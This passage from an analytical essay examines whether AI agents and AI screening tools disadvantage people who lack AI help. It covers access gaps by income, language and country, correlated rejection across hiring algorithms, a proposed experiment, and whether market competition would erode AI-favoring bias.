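The person giving the instructions matters too. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write a strategy for agents that would bargain over a used Toyota. Sellers could get $18,000 elsewhere and buyers could pay $22,000 elsewhere, so everyone wanted as much of the $4,000 difference as possible. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, while using a better model made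 little difference.

Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest it could become a new source of inequality. Anthropic found nearly the reverse. The choice of model changed prices, but telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. The results may differ because Anthropic based each agent's instructions on the participant's answers in a short interview, whereas Imas and colleagues' participants wrote a full strategy and could test it repeatedly. If machine fluency matters in real markets, giving Denise and a large firm the same agent would not make them equal.

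### Income

ChatGPT's free plan has included unlimited text messages since August 2026 (Bonifacic, *ChatGPT*, 2026). The update that removed the limit also gave paying subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans an option for more reliable answers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* (2026).

OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists the Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. Each higher tier allows more use, and only the $500 plan includes the "Ultrafast" service. In Sharp and colleagues' terms, the free plan makes basic help available, while subscribers pay for quality and quantity.

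Few people pay for expensive AI plans. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card payments by 174 million US consumers and found that 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Nearly all of those paying spent $30 a month or less. These figures exclude free accounts and services that employers pay for.

The table combines these payment data with a Census Bureau survey from June 2025, reported in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

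| Measure in the US | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the household used AI in the past two months | Income under $25,000 and income of $150,000 or more | 40.2% and 76.7% |
| Someone in the household used AI in the past two months | No high school diploma and high school diploma only | 29.6% and 46.1% |
| Person pays for a major AI service | Income over $200,000 compared with under $50,000 | 1.7 times as likely |
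| Person pays for a major AI service | Under 55 compared with 55 or older | 1.8 times as likely |

The household figures may already be out of date. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman) reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Even so, many people remain unassisted. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which half of US adults had never used a chatbot.

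Differences between countries are larger, at least for Claude. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of the population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Singapore therefore used Claude about 23 times as much per working-age person as Nigeria did.

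In Anthropic's data, countries with 1% higher GDP per person had 0.7% higher Claude use per person. At that rate, a country twice as rich as another would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per person. Strauss (2026) objects in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* that income does not explain the differences among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives.

The gap between countries in Claude use seems to be growing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48% between two reports. But within the US, Anthropic (2026) estimated in January that use per person could even out in two to five years if the trend continued. These figures cover only Claude, and Sharp and colleagues point to ChatGPT's rapid growth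 in low- and middle-income countries.

### Language

Speakers of some languages may get a worse agent and pay more for it. Language models tend to make more mistakes in languages with few books and websites, because they usually have far less text to learn from. Developers often pay for a model by the token, a short piece of text. Models usually split less common languages into more tokens, so the same text can cost more to process.

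Suppose a complaint takes 1,000 tokens in English and 2,500 in another language. At the same price per token, having an agent read the second version would cost two and a half times as much. It would also use more of the limited number of tokens that a model can handle at once. Users of a free chatbot don't see the extra cost, but a charity building an agent for speakers of that language would have to pay it.

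Sharp and colleagues list language support among the barriers to access but don't measure its effect. The Claude figures suggest that language isn't the main barrier everywhere, since English is Nigeria's official language and Nigeria's use of Claude was still below Indonesia's. AI can also remove a language barrier. If Denise had moved to a country whose language she barely spoke, a model that wrote well in that language could help her apply for jobs there, even if it worked less well in her own.

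### Age, literacy and disability

Older people are less likely to pay for AI, but distrust may not be the reason. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for them personally. Other possible reasons include a lack of experience, less need for AI at work and a preference for dealing with people. The survey data on education suggest that literacy might matter too, though education is also linked to income and type of job.

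People who struggle with forms could tell an agent what they want in ordinary speech and have it fill in the forms. Sharp and colleagues expect agents to require less technical skill as such interfaces improve. But checking an agent's work can still be hard. Someone who can't read a tenancy agreement may not notice that the agent has accepted the wrong rent.

An agent might be the only practical way for a disabled person to use a badly designed website. Pattison and colleagues compare agents with screen readers, programs that read pages aloud to blind people, which the law has long protected. But many websites block automated visitors. If a clinic's booking page does so, a patient whose tremor makes typing difficult could lose the help they need to book, while other patients could still book by hand.

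Sharp and colleagues also warn that people with fewer alternatives are likely to depend more on agents and therefore suffer more when an agent fails or the service goes down. They mention disability as an inequality that could interact with unequal access to agents, but they don't estimate how many disabled people would gain or lose.

### The Invisibility Hypothesis

People with few records for an AI system to check might lose out even with a good agent. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) predict that AI systems that allocate credit, contracts and insurance will favor people whose identity, transactions and work the systems can verify. They worry most about informal workers and small producers in poorer countries.

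A market trader who has repaid every debt for 20 years, always in cash, could be refused a loan because a lender's AI system finds no record of the payments. Without the loan, the trader can't open a shop that would have a bank account and formal invoices, so the next application has no better records to support it. Lechuga López and Lara expect exclusion to reinforce itself in this way, and they think it could happen long before robots replace anyone's physical work.

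This is a hypothesis, as the paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether AI lenders or buyers exclude more people than the systems they replace. Lenders relied on formal records long before language models, and AI could let them use more kinds of records, such as photographs of a handwritten account book. A useful test would compare refusal rates before and after a lender adopted AI, both for people with formal records and for people without them.

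The mechanism also differs from an AI-favoring bias. A better-written application would not help the trader if the lender accepted only bank statements. The two problems could still add up for someone with few records and no AI help.

### Will falling prices close the gap?

There is a good case that competition will make capable AI cheap. Egan and colleagues found that consumers are very sensitive to price and increasingly treat the main AI services as interchangeable. Only 20% to 45% of subscribers stay with a provider for a year. Egan and colleagues expect consumers to keep a large share of the benefits unless one company's models become much better than the others.

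Another way to avoid subscription fees is to download an open-weight model, but Sharp and colleagues caution that users then need computing power and technical skill. The small models that run on an ordinary laptop can also be much weaker. In a hiring experiment by Pagan and colleagues, such models wrote cover letters that scored low.

A lower price also doesn't always buy more use. *'A new renaissance of creativity'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI halved the usage included in its $200 plan when it introduced the $500 one. OpenAI says the smaller allowance reflects more efficient models, so subscribers may still get more than half as much done as before.

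Cheap agents would probably help most with tasks that don't involve a rival. If a free agent can fill in Denise's tax return correctly, it doesn't matter to her that someone else has a better agent. In Liang and Xu's results, the middle group of models almost never accepted a deal that lost money for one side, which suggests that a mid-level agent is also good enough to avoid bad contracts.

Bargaining is different because the other side's agent can improve too. Denise's free agent next year might be better than today's most expensive one, but a supplier could still get a better price from her by using next year's best model. Because so few consumers buy expensive plans, any better agent she faces may be more likely to belong to a company than to a neighbor. Sharp and colleagues propose regular comparisons of free and premium agents on the same tasks, which would show whether the gap is closing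 as prices fall.

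## How could exclusion across many AI systems be measured?

To measure exclusion across many AI systems, researchers have to track the same people through every system and count how many fail in all of them. In the largest such count, 4% of the people who applied to ten positions through one screening company failed at all ten, more than chance would produce. But that company scored applicants on online games, and its records don't show who used AI. Nobody has run the experiment needed to test the argument about unassisted people.

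### Why testing one system at a time isn't enough

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues give an example in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). Three companies each assess the same ten excellent candidates, and each wrongly rejects two. An auditor who checks the companies separately finds a 20% error rate at each one. If the companies reject different people, six candidates lose one chance each and still have two left. If they all reject the same two, those two candidates lose all three chances.

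Toups and colleagues looked for this pattern in commercial systems that classify images, speech and text, with three rival systems for each task. On all 11 datasets, the three systems failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Improvements to one system rarely corrected these shared failures. Amazon's tool for judging the tone of a text corrected 303 of its errors on one dataset between 2020 and 2021, but none were on texts that both rivals also got wrong. So even if every vendor improves its product after an audit, the people whom every system fails may benefit little.

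### Counting rejection everywhere

Systemic rejection means that every decision-maker to whom a person applies turns that person down. For a group of people who each apply to k positions, the observed rate is:

people with k rejections ÷ people in the group

Some people will fail everywhere through bad luck, so the observed rate needs a baseline. If the positions a person applies to reject shares f₁, f₂, … fₖ of their applicants, and the decisions are independent, the chance of k rejections is:

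f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ

Because people apply to different positions, the baseline for the group is the average of this product over everyone in it.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divided the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 matches chance, and a higher ratio means that failures are concentrated on the same people, a pattern they call outcome homogenization.

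Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them.

| How the employers decide | Rejected by all ten | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.5¹⁰ × 1,000 ≈ 1 | 1 |
| Each rejects 98% of one small group (50 people) and 47.5% of everyone else | About 41 | About 42 |
| All use the same scores and the same cut-off | 500 | 512 |

In all three rows, every employer rejects 50% of applicants. In the second row, an auditor could find the problem at a single employer, but only if they knew which 50 people to check. Employers seldom know who wrote an application unaided.

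A high ratio doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Every law firm should turn down an applicant for a lawyer's job who hasn't passed the bar exam, and weak candidates will fail in many places for good reasons. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for how hard each case is, because a case that is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another, or for a person. That choice is defensible for images and speech. In hiring, it means an investigator can use the ratio to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the rejections were fair.

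The usually suspected cause of a high ratio is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. In the experiments in *Picking on the Same Person*, sharing training data reliably led systems to fail more of the same people. Sharing an underlying model did so only sometimes, depending on how the researchers had adapted it. Counting the vendors in a market is therefore a poor substitute for counting the people who fail.

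### Three million applicants and one vendor

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) did this count for real job seekers. They used records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for other firms. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and include 3,372,132 applicants, 4,197,168 applications, 1,746 positions and 156 employers.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". Positions received an average of 2,404 applications, and 41.8% of them scored below 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues treat a "do not recommend" as a rejection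 because recruiters could hardly read so many applications, but the researchers didn't see the employers' final decisions.

Anyone who applied again within 330 days kept the same game results. Because 42 of the models served more than one company, a person could apply to two employers and unknowingly get a single assessment. This was rare, and more often different models assessed the applicant but weighted the same results in similar ways.

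Of the people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% were rejected from all four, and of those who applied to exactly ten, 4% were rejected from all ten. If each position had independently rejected half its applicants, which is roughly the actual rate, these figures would have been 6% and 0.1%. The rate of rejection from every position was significantly higher, at every number of applications, than the study's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate. The ten-application figure is less certain because only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 20 people, whereas 35,712 applied to exactly four.

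To test whether these people could have passed a screen by applying elsewhere, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score a random sample of 939 applicants with 495 of its models. The least successful applicant passed 52 of them, though passing only puts an application in front of a recruiter. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models that person had actually faced, leaving about 145 models per person on average. Under that limit, people had to apply to 25 positions to push the systemic rejection rate below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

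Bommasani and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere matched the rate expected if companies decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess in their own data may be specific to centralized screening. This comparison is limited because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants vary in quality, and independent recruiters who recognized the same weak candidates would also reject the same people. Without a measure of applicants' quality, researchers can't separate that effect from the vendor's.

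The study offers a method and a warning for the argument about AI-favoring bias, but no estimate. Its data end in December 2022, before employers could have adopted today's language models, and its scores came from games, so unassisted writing like Denise's would not have affected them.

### How pooling hid racial gaps

The same records show how an average over many jobs can conceal bias. Under the "four-fifths rule", US regulators may investigate an employer if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes.

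When positions were examined individually, 10.6% of those with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, and these positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and they received about 15% of applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants in those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. These figures cover only the minority of applicants who reported their race.

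Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains the discrepancy with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
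| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

An audit of unassisted applicants could go wrong in the same way. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the advantage of AI-written summaries was much larger in sales and accounting than in agriculture. If a vendor served all three fields and published one average, Denise's prospects as a bookkeeper would look better than they were.

### Do language models reject the same people?

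Employers who use different language models may still reject the same candidates. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. The models' errors, measured against human ratings, were correlated, especially among the more accurate models. The researchers then simulated 20 employers filling the same kind of job, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. That share would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the employers had chosen independently, and 75% if they had all used the same model.

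*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred a rival. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models came to agree about skills and qualifications. It also made eight of the ten models less favorable to older candidates. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for the older group and 14.5% for the younger one. Bone and colleagues conclude that auditing each model separately isn't enough.

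Their percentages probably overstate the exclusion a job seeker would face. All ten models compared a synthetic candidate with the same single rival for the same vacancy, while a real candidate meets different rivals at each employer. Neither study varied whether AI had helped with the application. An inexpensive test could give ten models each candidate's full CV with either the candidate's own letter or an AI version, then count how many candidates all ten reject with each version. Because models tend to favor AI prose, as Żatuchin found, the candidates' own letters might well do worse, but including the full CV could shrink the difference.

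### If the number of jobs is fixed, what is the wrong?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms exclude more people than varied ones. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up jobless whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A firm whose favorite is taken hires the next person on its list, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. On this view, counting who clears a fixed cut-off is misleading because it treats a market with varied algorithms as if it had more jobs.

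Kim and colleagues' results fit this objection. In their simulation of 60 applicants and 30 jobs, a shared model produced the most systemic rejection at the screening stage, but the people who were hired got jobs they liked better because they had more offers to choose from. Extra applications also helped less under a shared model. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. That might even protect Denise, who can't apply as often as a rival with an agent.

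Critics of monoculture have raised objections that don't depend on the total number of exclusions. The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that people whom every algorithm screens out could reasonably object if a cheap alternative would spread human attention more widely. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance when the season began, and that human attention is worth little to most people who don't get the job. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes monoculture as a severe bottleneck, which can keep people from many different paths in life at once. A related worry is that the same people will lose year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will respond to new credentials and recent job performance.

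That last reply is the least convincing, because someone who never gets hired has no recent job performance to show, which is how one loss leads to the next.

Bias can also harm unassisted people without raising the total number of people left out. Suppose 100 equally good applicants, half of them unassisted, compete for 60 jobs. Fair evaluators would leave about 20 people from each half without a job. Biased ones might leave out 30 unassisted people and 10 assisted ones. Forty people are jobless either way, but ten unassisted people have lost their places because of how they wrote. This is wrong because of the bias, and 60 different algorithms with the same bias would do as much damage as one. Hedden and Raghavan allow that variety protects groups when every algorithm is heavily biased against some group or other, but it can't do much if all the algorithms are biased against the same group.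 Studies should therefore measure the difference in systemic rejection between unassisted and assisted people of similar ability.

Two further points limit the objection. First, many decisions have no fixed number of winners. A shop can grant every valid refund, so if its software underrates Denise's complaint, she loses and no other customer gains. Second, Hedden and Raghavan themselves find it a fairly compelling argument against monoculture that a shared system may never reveal the value of the people it passes over. In their simulations, firms with separate information learned more about which candidates were best than firms that shared a single source, although pooling everyone's information largely closed that gap. An employer whose software screens out applicants who write plain prose would likewise never find out how well they work.

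### A study that would test the argument

A proper test would vary who gets AI help and then follow each person's entire job search. Researchers have already tried the main parts of such a test separately.

Wiles and colleagues randomized writing help for job seekers on one platform, but they followed them for about two months at most and couldn't tell whether the people they helped took jobs from others. Cui and colleagues had logs showing, for each application, whether the worker clicked on the site's AI tool and how long the worker then spent editing. On the employer's side, *Better Together* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for one engineering job to either an AI-assisted hiring process or an ordinary one. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026), researchers randomized job recommendations among people registered with the French public employment service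 and tracked their clicks, applications and hires.

Put together, a study might run like this:

1. A public employment service recruits job seekers in many towns, with their consent to link their records across employers.
2. A lottery decides who gets a good AI writing tool. In some towns it goes to a tenth of participants and in others to most of them. Comparing people without the tool across towns shows how much other people's AI use costs them.
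3. A third group gets help from a human editor. If blind readers find the two kinds of edited letter equally good but AI screeners prefer the AI ones, the difference is bias and not clarity.
4. Participating employers randomly send some applications to AI screeners and others to recruiters.
5. After a year, everyone gets the tool, and the study continues for another year. If the gap between the groups closes quickly, the early losses didn't carry over. If it persists, they did.

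The main outcomes would be interviews and offers from all sources, income over the two years, and hours spent applying. Researchers could add refunds, tenancies and loans, since the argument isn't only about jobs. They would also compare systemic rejection in each group with that group's own baseline, because a small penalty raises the chance of repeated rejection even when decisions are independent. If assisted people fail 50% of their screens and unassisted people fail 55%, the chance of failing ten in a row is 0.10% for assisted people and 0.25% for unassisted people. A shared bias that hit the same unassisted people each time would push their rate above 0.25%.

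The study would need roughly 1,900 people in each group, each with ten screened applications, to reliably distinguish a systemic rejection rate of 6% from one of 4%. It would need even more people because the design varies whole towns rather than individuals. In four years of pymetrics data, only 1,407 people applied to ten or more positions.

People without the tool could also open a free chatbot, and researchers couldn't reasonably forbid it. The experiment would then measure the effect of being offered help, which is smaller than the effect of using it. The volunteers might also be unrepresentative. About a fifth of the job seekers the French researchers invited signed up, and people who avoid AI might be especially reluctant to join a study about it.

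### Who holds the data?

No single organization has the records such a study would need.

| Missing information | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|
| One person's scores from many employers' software | Screening vendors, each for its own clients |
| Interviews, offers and reasons for rejection | Employers |
| Whether AI helped with a particular application | Job sites with their own writing tools, AI companies and the applicants themselves |
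| Income and time out of work | Tax and employment agencies |
| Hours lost to applications and appeals | Usually nobody, so researchers would have to ask |

The third row is the hardest to fill. Cui and colleagues call current AI detectors error-prone and unreliable, and a site's own logs don't record whether a worker drafted a letter in ChatGPT. Asking applicants would help, but they might not admit to using AI if they thought an employer would see the answer.

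Vendors have little reason to share their data. pymetrics let the researchers publish any findings except confidential company information, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU already requires of very large online platforms. They also suggest that US agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data, because the workforce reports that employers now file are aggregated and can't show what happened to one person at several companies.

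Linking those records would create a risk, because an employer who obtained the file could see how many other employers had already rejected Denise.

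## Would market competition remove the preference?

Competition would probably weaken a strong preference for AI-made material, but a weak one could last because it costs employers little. In the estimate below, a bias that keeps nine of 50 deserving unassisted people out of jobs costs the employer only about £90 a year per hire. Studies of race and sex discrimination suggest that competition reduces bias slowly and incompletely. There is little sign so far that employers or software vendors have acted to correct AI-favoring bias.

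### Becker's argument

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker argued that employers lose money by discriminating. Lang and Lehmann explain a simple version of his model in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* (2012). A prejudiced employer acts as if each worker from a disliked group cost d more than the wage. The employer therefore hires from that group only if its members accept wages at least d below those of other workers.

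The same reasoning can apply to AI evaluators. Suppose a good bookkeeper brings in £40,000 a year for a firm, with or without AI help. If most firms' evaluators favor AI-assisted applicants, assisted bookkeepers might be paid £35,000 and equally good unassisted ones £32,000.

1. A biased firm hires ten assisted bookkeepers and keeps £5,000 on each, or £50,000 in total.
2. An unbiased firm hires ten unassisted bookkeepers and keeps £8,000 on each, or £80,000.
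3. The unbiased firm uses the extra £30,000 to expand or cut its prices, and new firms copy it.
4. These firms compete for unassisted bookkeepers until their pay also reaches £35,000.

A biased firm may survive competition and keep hiring only assisted people. But its bias no longer hurts Denise, because other firms will pay her what her work is worth. If every bookkeeper earns the same salary from the start, the unbiased firm gains by hiring better people instead of cheaper ones.

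The result depends on three conditions:

- New firms can enter the market. Sandra Black (1999), in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*, notes that Becker thought biased employers could survive indefinitely where competition was weak.
- Unbiased firms have enough jobs for everyone whom biased firms turn away.
- The bias costs enough for owners to notice it, or for biased firms to lose business without knowing why.

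Under the second condition, the least biased employers matter more than the average one. Lang and Lehmann describe a test in which Charles and Guryan compared US states. The racial wage gap was larger in states where the least prejudiced tenth of people were more prejudiced, but it was unrelated to prejudice at the middle or top of the range. So if a fifth of bookkeepers are unassisted, fair evaluators at about a fifth of firms might be enough, as long as unassisted people can find those firms.

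### How bias can survive competition

In a 1995 model by the economist Dan Black, one of several that Lang and Lehmann review, workers who face bias have to spend time finding fair employers. Suppose each job Denise tries for costs her £100 in time, and a fifth of employers would reject her whatever she did. Each real chance of a job then costs her £100 ÷ 0.8 = £125. Because searching is expensive, she accepts worse offers, and even fair employers can pay her less. Lang and Lehmann calculate that this can produce a 10% pay gap when only 10% of firms refuse to hire a group. The biased firms still earn less, however, so enough fair newcomers would eventually drive them out.

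Rosén's 1997 model does not assume that employers are prejudiced. Applicants know how well a job suits them, but employers learn this only after choosing someone. If unassisted people get fewer offers, they start applying for jobs that suit them less well. Employers then have a sound reason to prefer assisted applicants, who can be choosier. Equal treatment is possible in the model but unstable, because once one firm slightly favors a group, the others gain by favoring it too.

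A slight preference for AI prose could give the market that first push. But AI could also push it the other way, because it makes applying so easy that assisted people may be the ones who apply for unsuitable jobs. That would give employers a reason to prefer Denise.

Lang, Manove and Dickens showed in 2005 how a tiny preference can cause a large pay gap. In their model, each firm advertises one wage and each worker applies for one job. Unassisted people know they would lose to any assisted rival, so they avoid the jobs assisted people want and apply to firms that pay less. If assisted applicants succeed 90% of the time, unassisted people earn 10% less. The higher-paying and lower-paying firms make the same profit, so competition doesn't put either at a disadvantage.

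This mechanism weakens when people can apply for many jobs at once, as they usually can. An employer may then benefit from choosing someone other firms overlook, because she is more likely to accept the offer.

In Coate and Loury's 1993 model, employers' expectations can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a bookkeeping course costs £2,000 and leads to a job worth an extra £5,000. The table uses invented pass rates for two hiring standards.

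| Hiring standard | Pass rate with the course | Pass rate without it | Expected gain from the course | Worth £2,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 30% | 50% × £5,000 = £2,500 | Yes |
| Strict | 30% | 5% | 25% × £5,000 = £1,250 | No |

If employers expect unassisted people to be unqualified, they demand stronger proof from them. Unassisted people then skip training, and the employers turn out to be right. A single firm that relaxed its standard would hire untrained people, so it would gain nothing by being fairer.

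Fryer, Goeree and Holt produced a similar pattern in a classroom experiment. "Purple" workers faced higher training costs than other workers for ten rounds, then equal costs for another 50. They continued to train less and get hired less after the costs became equal.

These models show that bias can last, but they don't show that AI-favoring bias will. Economists developed them mainly to explain racial gaps, and Lang and Lehmann find that no single model accounts for the gaps in both pay and employment. Unlike victims of racial discrimination, unassisted people can also escape the bias by using AI. If a chatbot costing £240 a year would remove a £3,000 pay gap, few people would accept the gap unless they had no access to AI or strongly objected to using it.

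### What happened when competition increased

US banks provide one of the best tests of Becker's argument, because states lifted restrictions on competition between them at different times from the 1970s onward. In *The Division of Spoils*, Black and Strahan (2001) found that men's wages in banking fell by about 12% after deregulation, while women's fell by only 3%. Protected banks had apparently been sharing their extra profits mainly with men. Competition narrowed the pay gap by cutting men's pay more than women's. Black also reports that women's share of managerial jobs rose by about four percentage points.

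She also describes a study of foreign competition in manufacturing. In industries dominated by a few firms, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of imports reduced the unexplained pay gap between men and women by about 6.6%, relative to industries that were already competitive. Trade still lowered women's relative pay overall, so the reduction in discrimination offset only part of the loss.

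Bank deregulation also made it easier to start companies in other industries. Levine, Rubinstein and Levkov (2014), in *Bank Deregulation and Racial Inequality in America*, used deregulation to test whether new firms reduce racial discrimination. In states with above-average racial bias, it removed only about a third of the initial wage gap between Black and white men after five years. It had no such effect in less biased states, although new firms appeared there too. Becker's argument predicts this difference, because competition can remove only the part of a gap that prejudice causes.

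*Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (Pager, 2016) followed up on a 2004 experiment in New York in which matched Black, white and Latino men applied for the same jobs. By 2010, after the financial crisis, 36% of the employers that had discriminated against the Black applicant were out of business, compared with 17% of the others. The sample included only 139 employers, and Pager cautions that those who discriminate may also make other bad decisions. Nearly two-thirds of the discriminating employers still survived a severe recession.

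Weber and Zulehner (2009), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, studied new firms in Austria. Firms with the lowest shares of women relative to their industry closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a typical share. The low-share firms that survived hired more women over time. A low share of women is only a rough sign of prejudice, but they controlled for many other characteristics of each firm's workforce.

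Their theoretical explanation, which fits AI evaluators well, is that new firms don't know how much their bias costs them. Some learn from disappointing profits and others close, but uninformed firms keep entering, so the market as a whole stays biased. Employers that buy new evaluators without testing them could sustain AI-favoring bias in the same way.

### Why software bias might disappear faster

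An employer with a biased evaluator has less reason to keep the bias than a prejudiced employer does. In Becker's model, the prejudiced employer wants to discriminate and is willing to pay to do so. Few employers care whether a cover letter sounds like a chatbot, so one who learned that this was affecting hiring would probably want to stop it.

Replacing software is also easier than replacing a prejudiced manager. Pagan and colleagues found that when evaluator models had both the CV and the letter, the applicant's choice of writing tool affected DeepSeek V3.2's rankings more than twice as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash's. An employer could switch models or add an instruction to judge only the content, though such instructions have had mixed results.

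An employer would still need to test the evaluator on its own hiring process. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the least biased evaluator when it had the CV but the most biased when it had only the letter, so a general ranking could lead the employer to choose the wrong model.

### What the bias costs an employer and the people rejected

Suppose an employer fills 100 jobs from 1,000 applicants, half of them unassisted. Merit follows the same bell curve in both groups. The evaluator measures it accurately but adds a bonus to AI-assisted applications. Without the bonus, 50 people from each group would get jobs.

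Suppose also that an improvement of one standard deviation in merit is worth £10,000 a year to the employer, and that each job is worth £5,000 a year more to an applicant than their next-best option.

| Bonus for AI help, in standard deviations | Unassisted people hired | Employer's loss per year | Employer's loss per hire | Loss to unassisted people who miss out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41 | £9,000 | £90 | £45,000 |
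| 0.4 | 33 | £34,000 | £340 | £85,000 |
| 1.0 | 13 | £168,000 | £1,680 | £185,000 |

With the smallest bonus, nine unassisted people lose their places to nine slightly weaker assisted people. The average difference within each swap is 0.1 standard deviations, which costs the employer £1,000 a year. The person who misses out loses £5,000. The nine people hired instead gain as much as the others lose, so most of the harm is an unfair transfer between applicants, which the employer has no financial reason to care about.

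Doubling the bonus from 0.2 to 0.4 roughly doubles the number of people who miss out but nearly quadruples the employer's loss, because each swap is also worse. The employer therefore has a strong incentive to fix a large bias but very little to fix a small one.

The money values are invented, but the number of displaced people in the first row is plausible. Nine of the 100 places go to different applicants, compared with about seven in 100 in Pagan and colleagues' worst pairing of writing tools. That experiment had a looser cut-off and no unassisted letters, so the comparison is only approximate. A less accurate evaluator would make the employer's loss even smaller. If its scores correlated at 0.5 with merit, the loss in the first row would be about £45 per hire.

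An employer would struggle to detect a £90 loss from its staff's performance. Even if it measured performance perfectly, it would need about 35,000 hires under the biased evaluator and another 35,000 under a fair one to detect the difference reliably. The employer could test the evaluator much more easily by scoring a few hundred applications with and without an AI rewrite.

### Why employers might keep a biased evaluator

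Few employers will run that test unless they suspect a problem, and they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. They also don't know which applicants used AI, so they can't compare results for users and non-users as they might for men and women. The law adds little pressure because people with worse writing tools aren't a legally protected group, as Pagan and colleagues note.

Competitive pressure is even weaker if rivals share the bias, which is likely if most US employers rely on the same few screening vendors, as Stanford HAI reports. Each firm then overlooks many of the same people, so none gains an advantage over the others. A firm with a fair evaluator could hire those people, but it would gain only £90 a year per hire.

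Competition could even reward the bias if ignoring it saved the employer money elsewhere. Suppose the software makes errors when reading unassisted CVs, staff correct them at £20 per CV, and skipping the corrections has the same effect as the 0.2 bonus in the table. With 500 unassisted applicants, the employer would save £10,000 by skipping the corrections and lose £9,000 through worse hires in the first year. If it counted only that year, it would choose the biased process, even though unassisted applicants would lose £45,000.

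Screening vendors also compete to please employers, not applicants. A company that sells both an evaluator and a writing tool could benefit from the bias, since applicants would have a reason to buy its writing tool. Pagan and colleagues recommend keeping the two roles separate.

The incentives differ outside hiring. A shopper can compare prices to see whether an agent overpaid for a well-written listing, which is easier than guessing how a rejected bookkeeper would have performed, so competition may correct shopping agents sooner. A court or benefits office won't lose its users to a fairer rival if its software favors AI-written claims, so the competition Becker described doesn't protect those users.

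### Have vendors or employers acted?

The clearest sign of a market response comes from a competitor, the testing company Criteria Corp, which warns employers that AI résumé tools tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. Competition might expose the bias this way, since a rival can profit by telling buyers about it. But relying on sales material has limits. Criteria Corp suggests that a tool based on ChatGPT will favor ChatGPT's résumés over Claude's, while Xu and colleagues found mixed results when models compared their own summaries with another model's.

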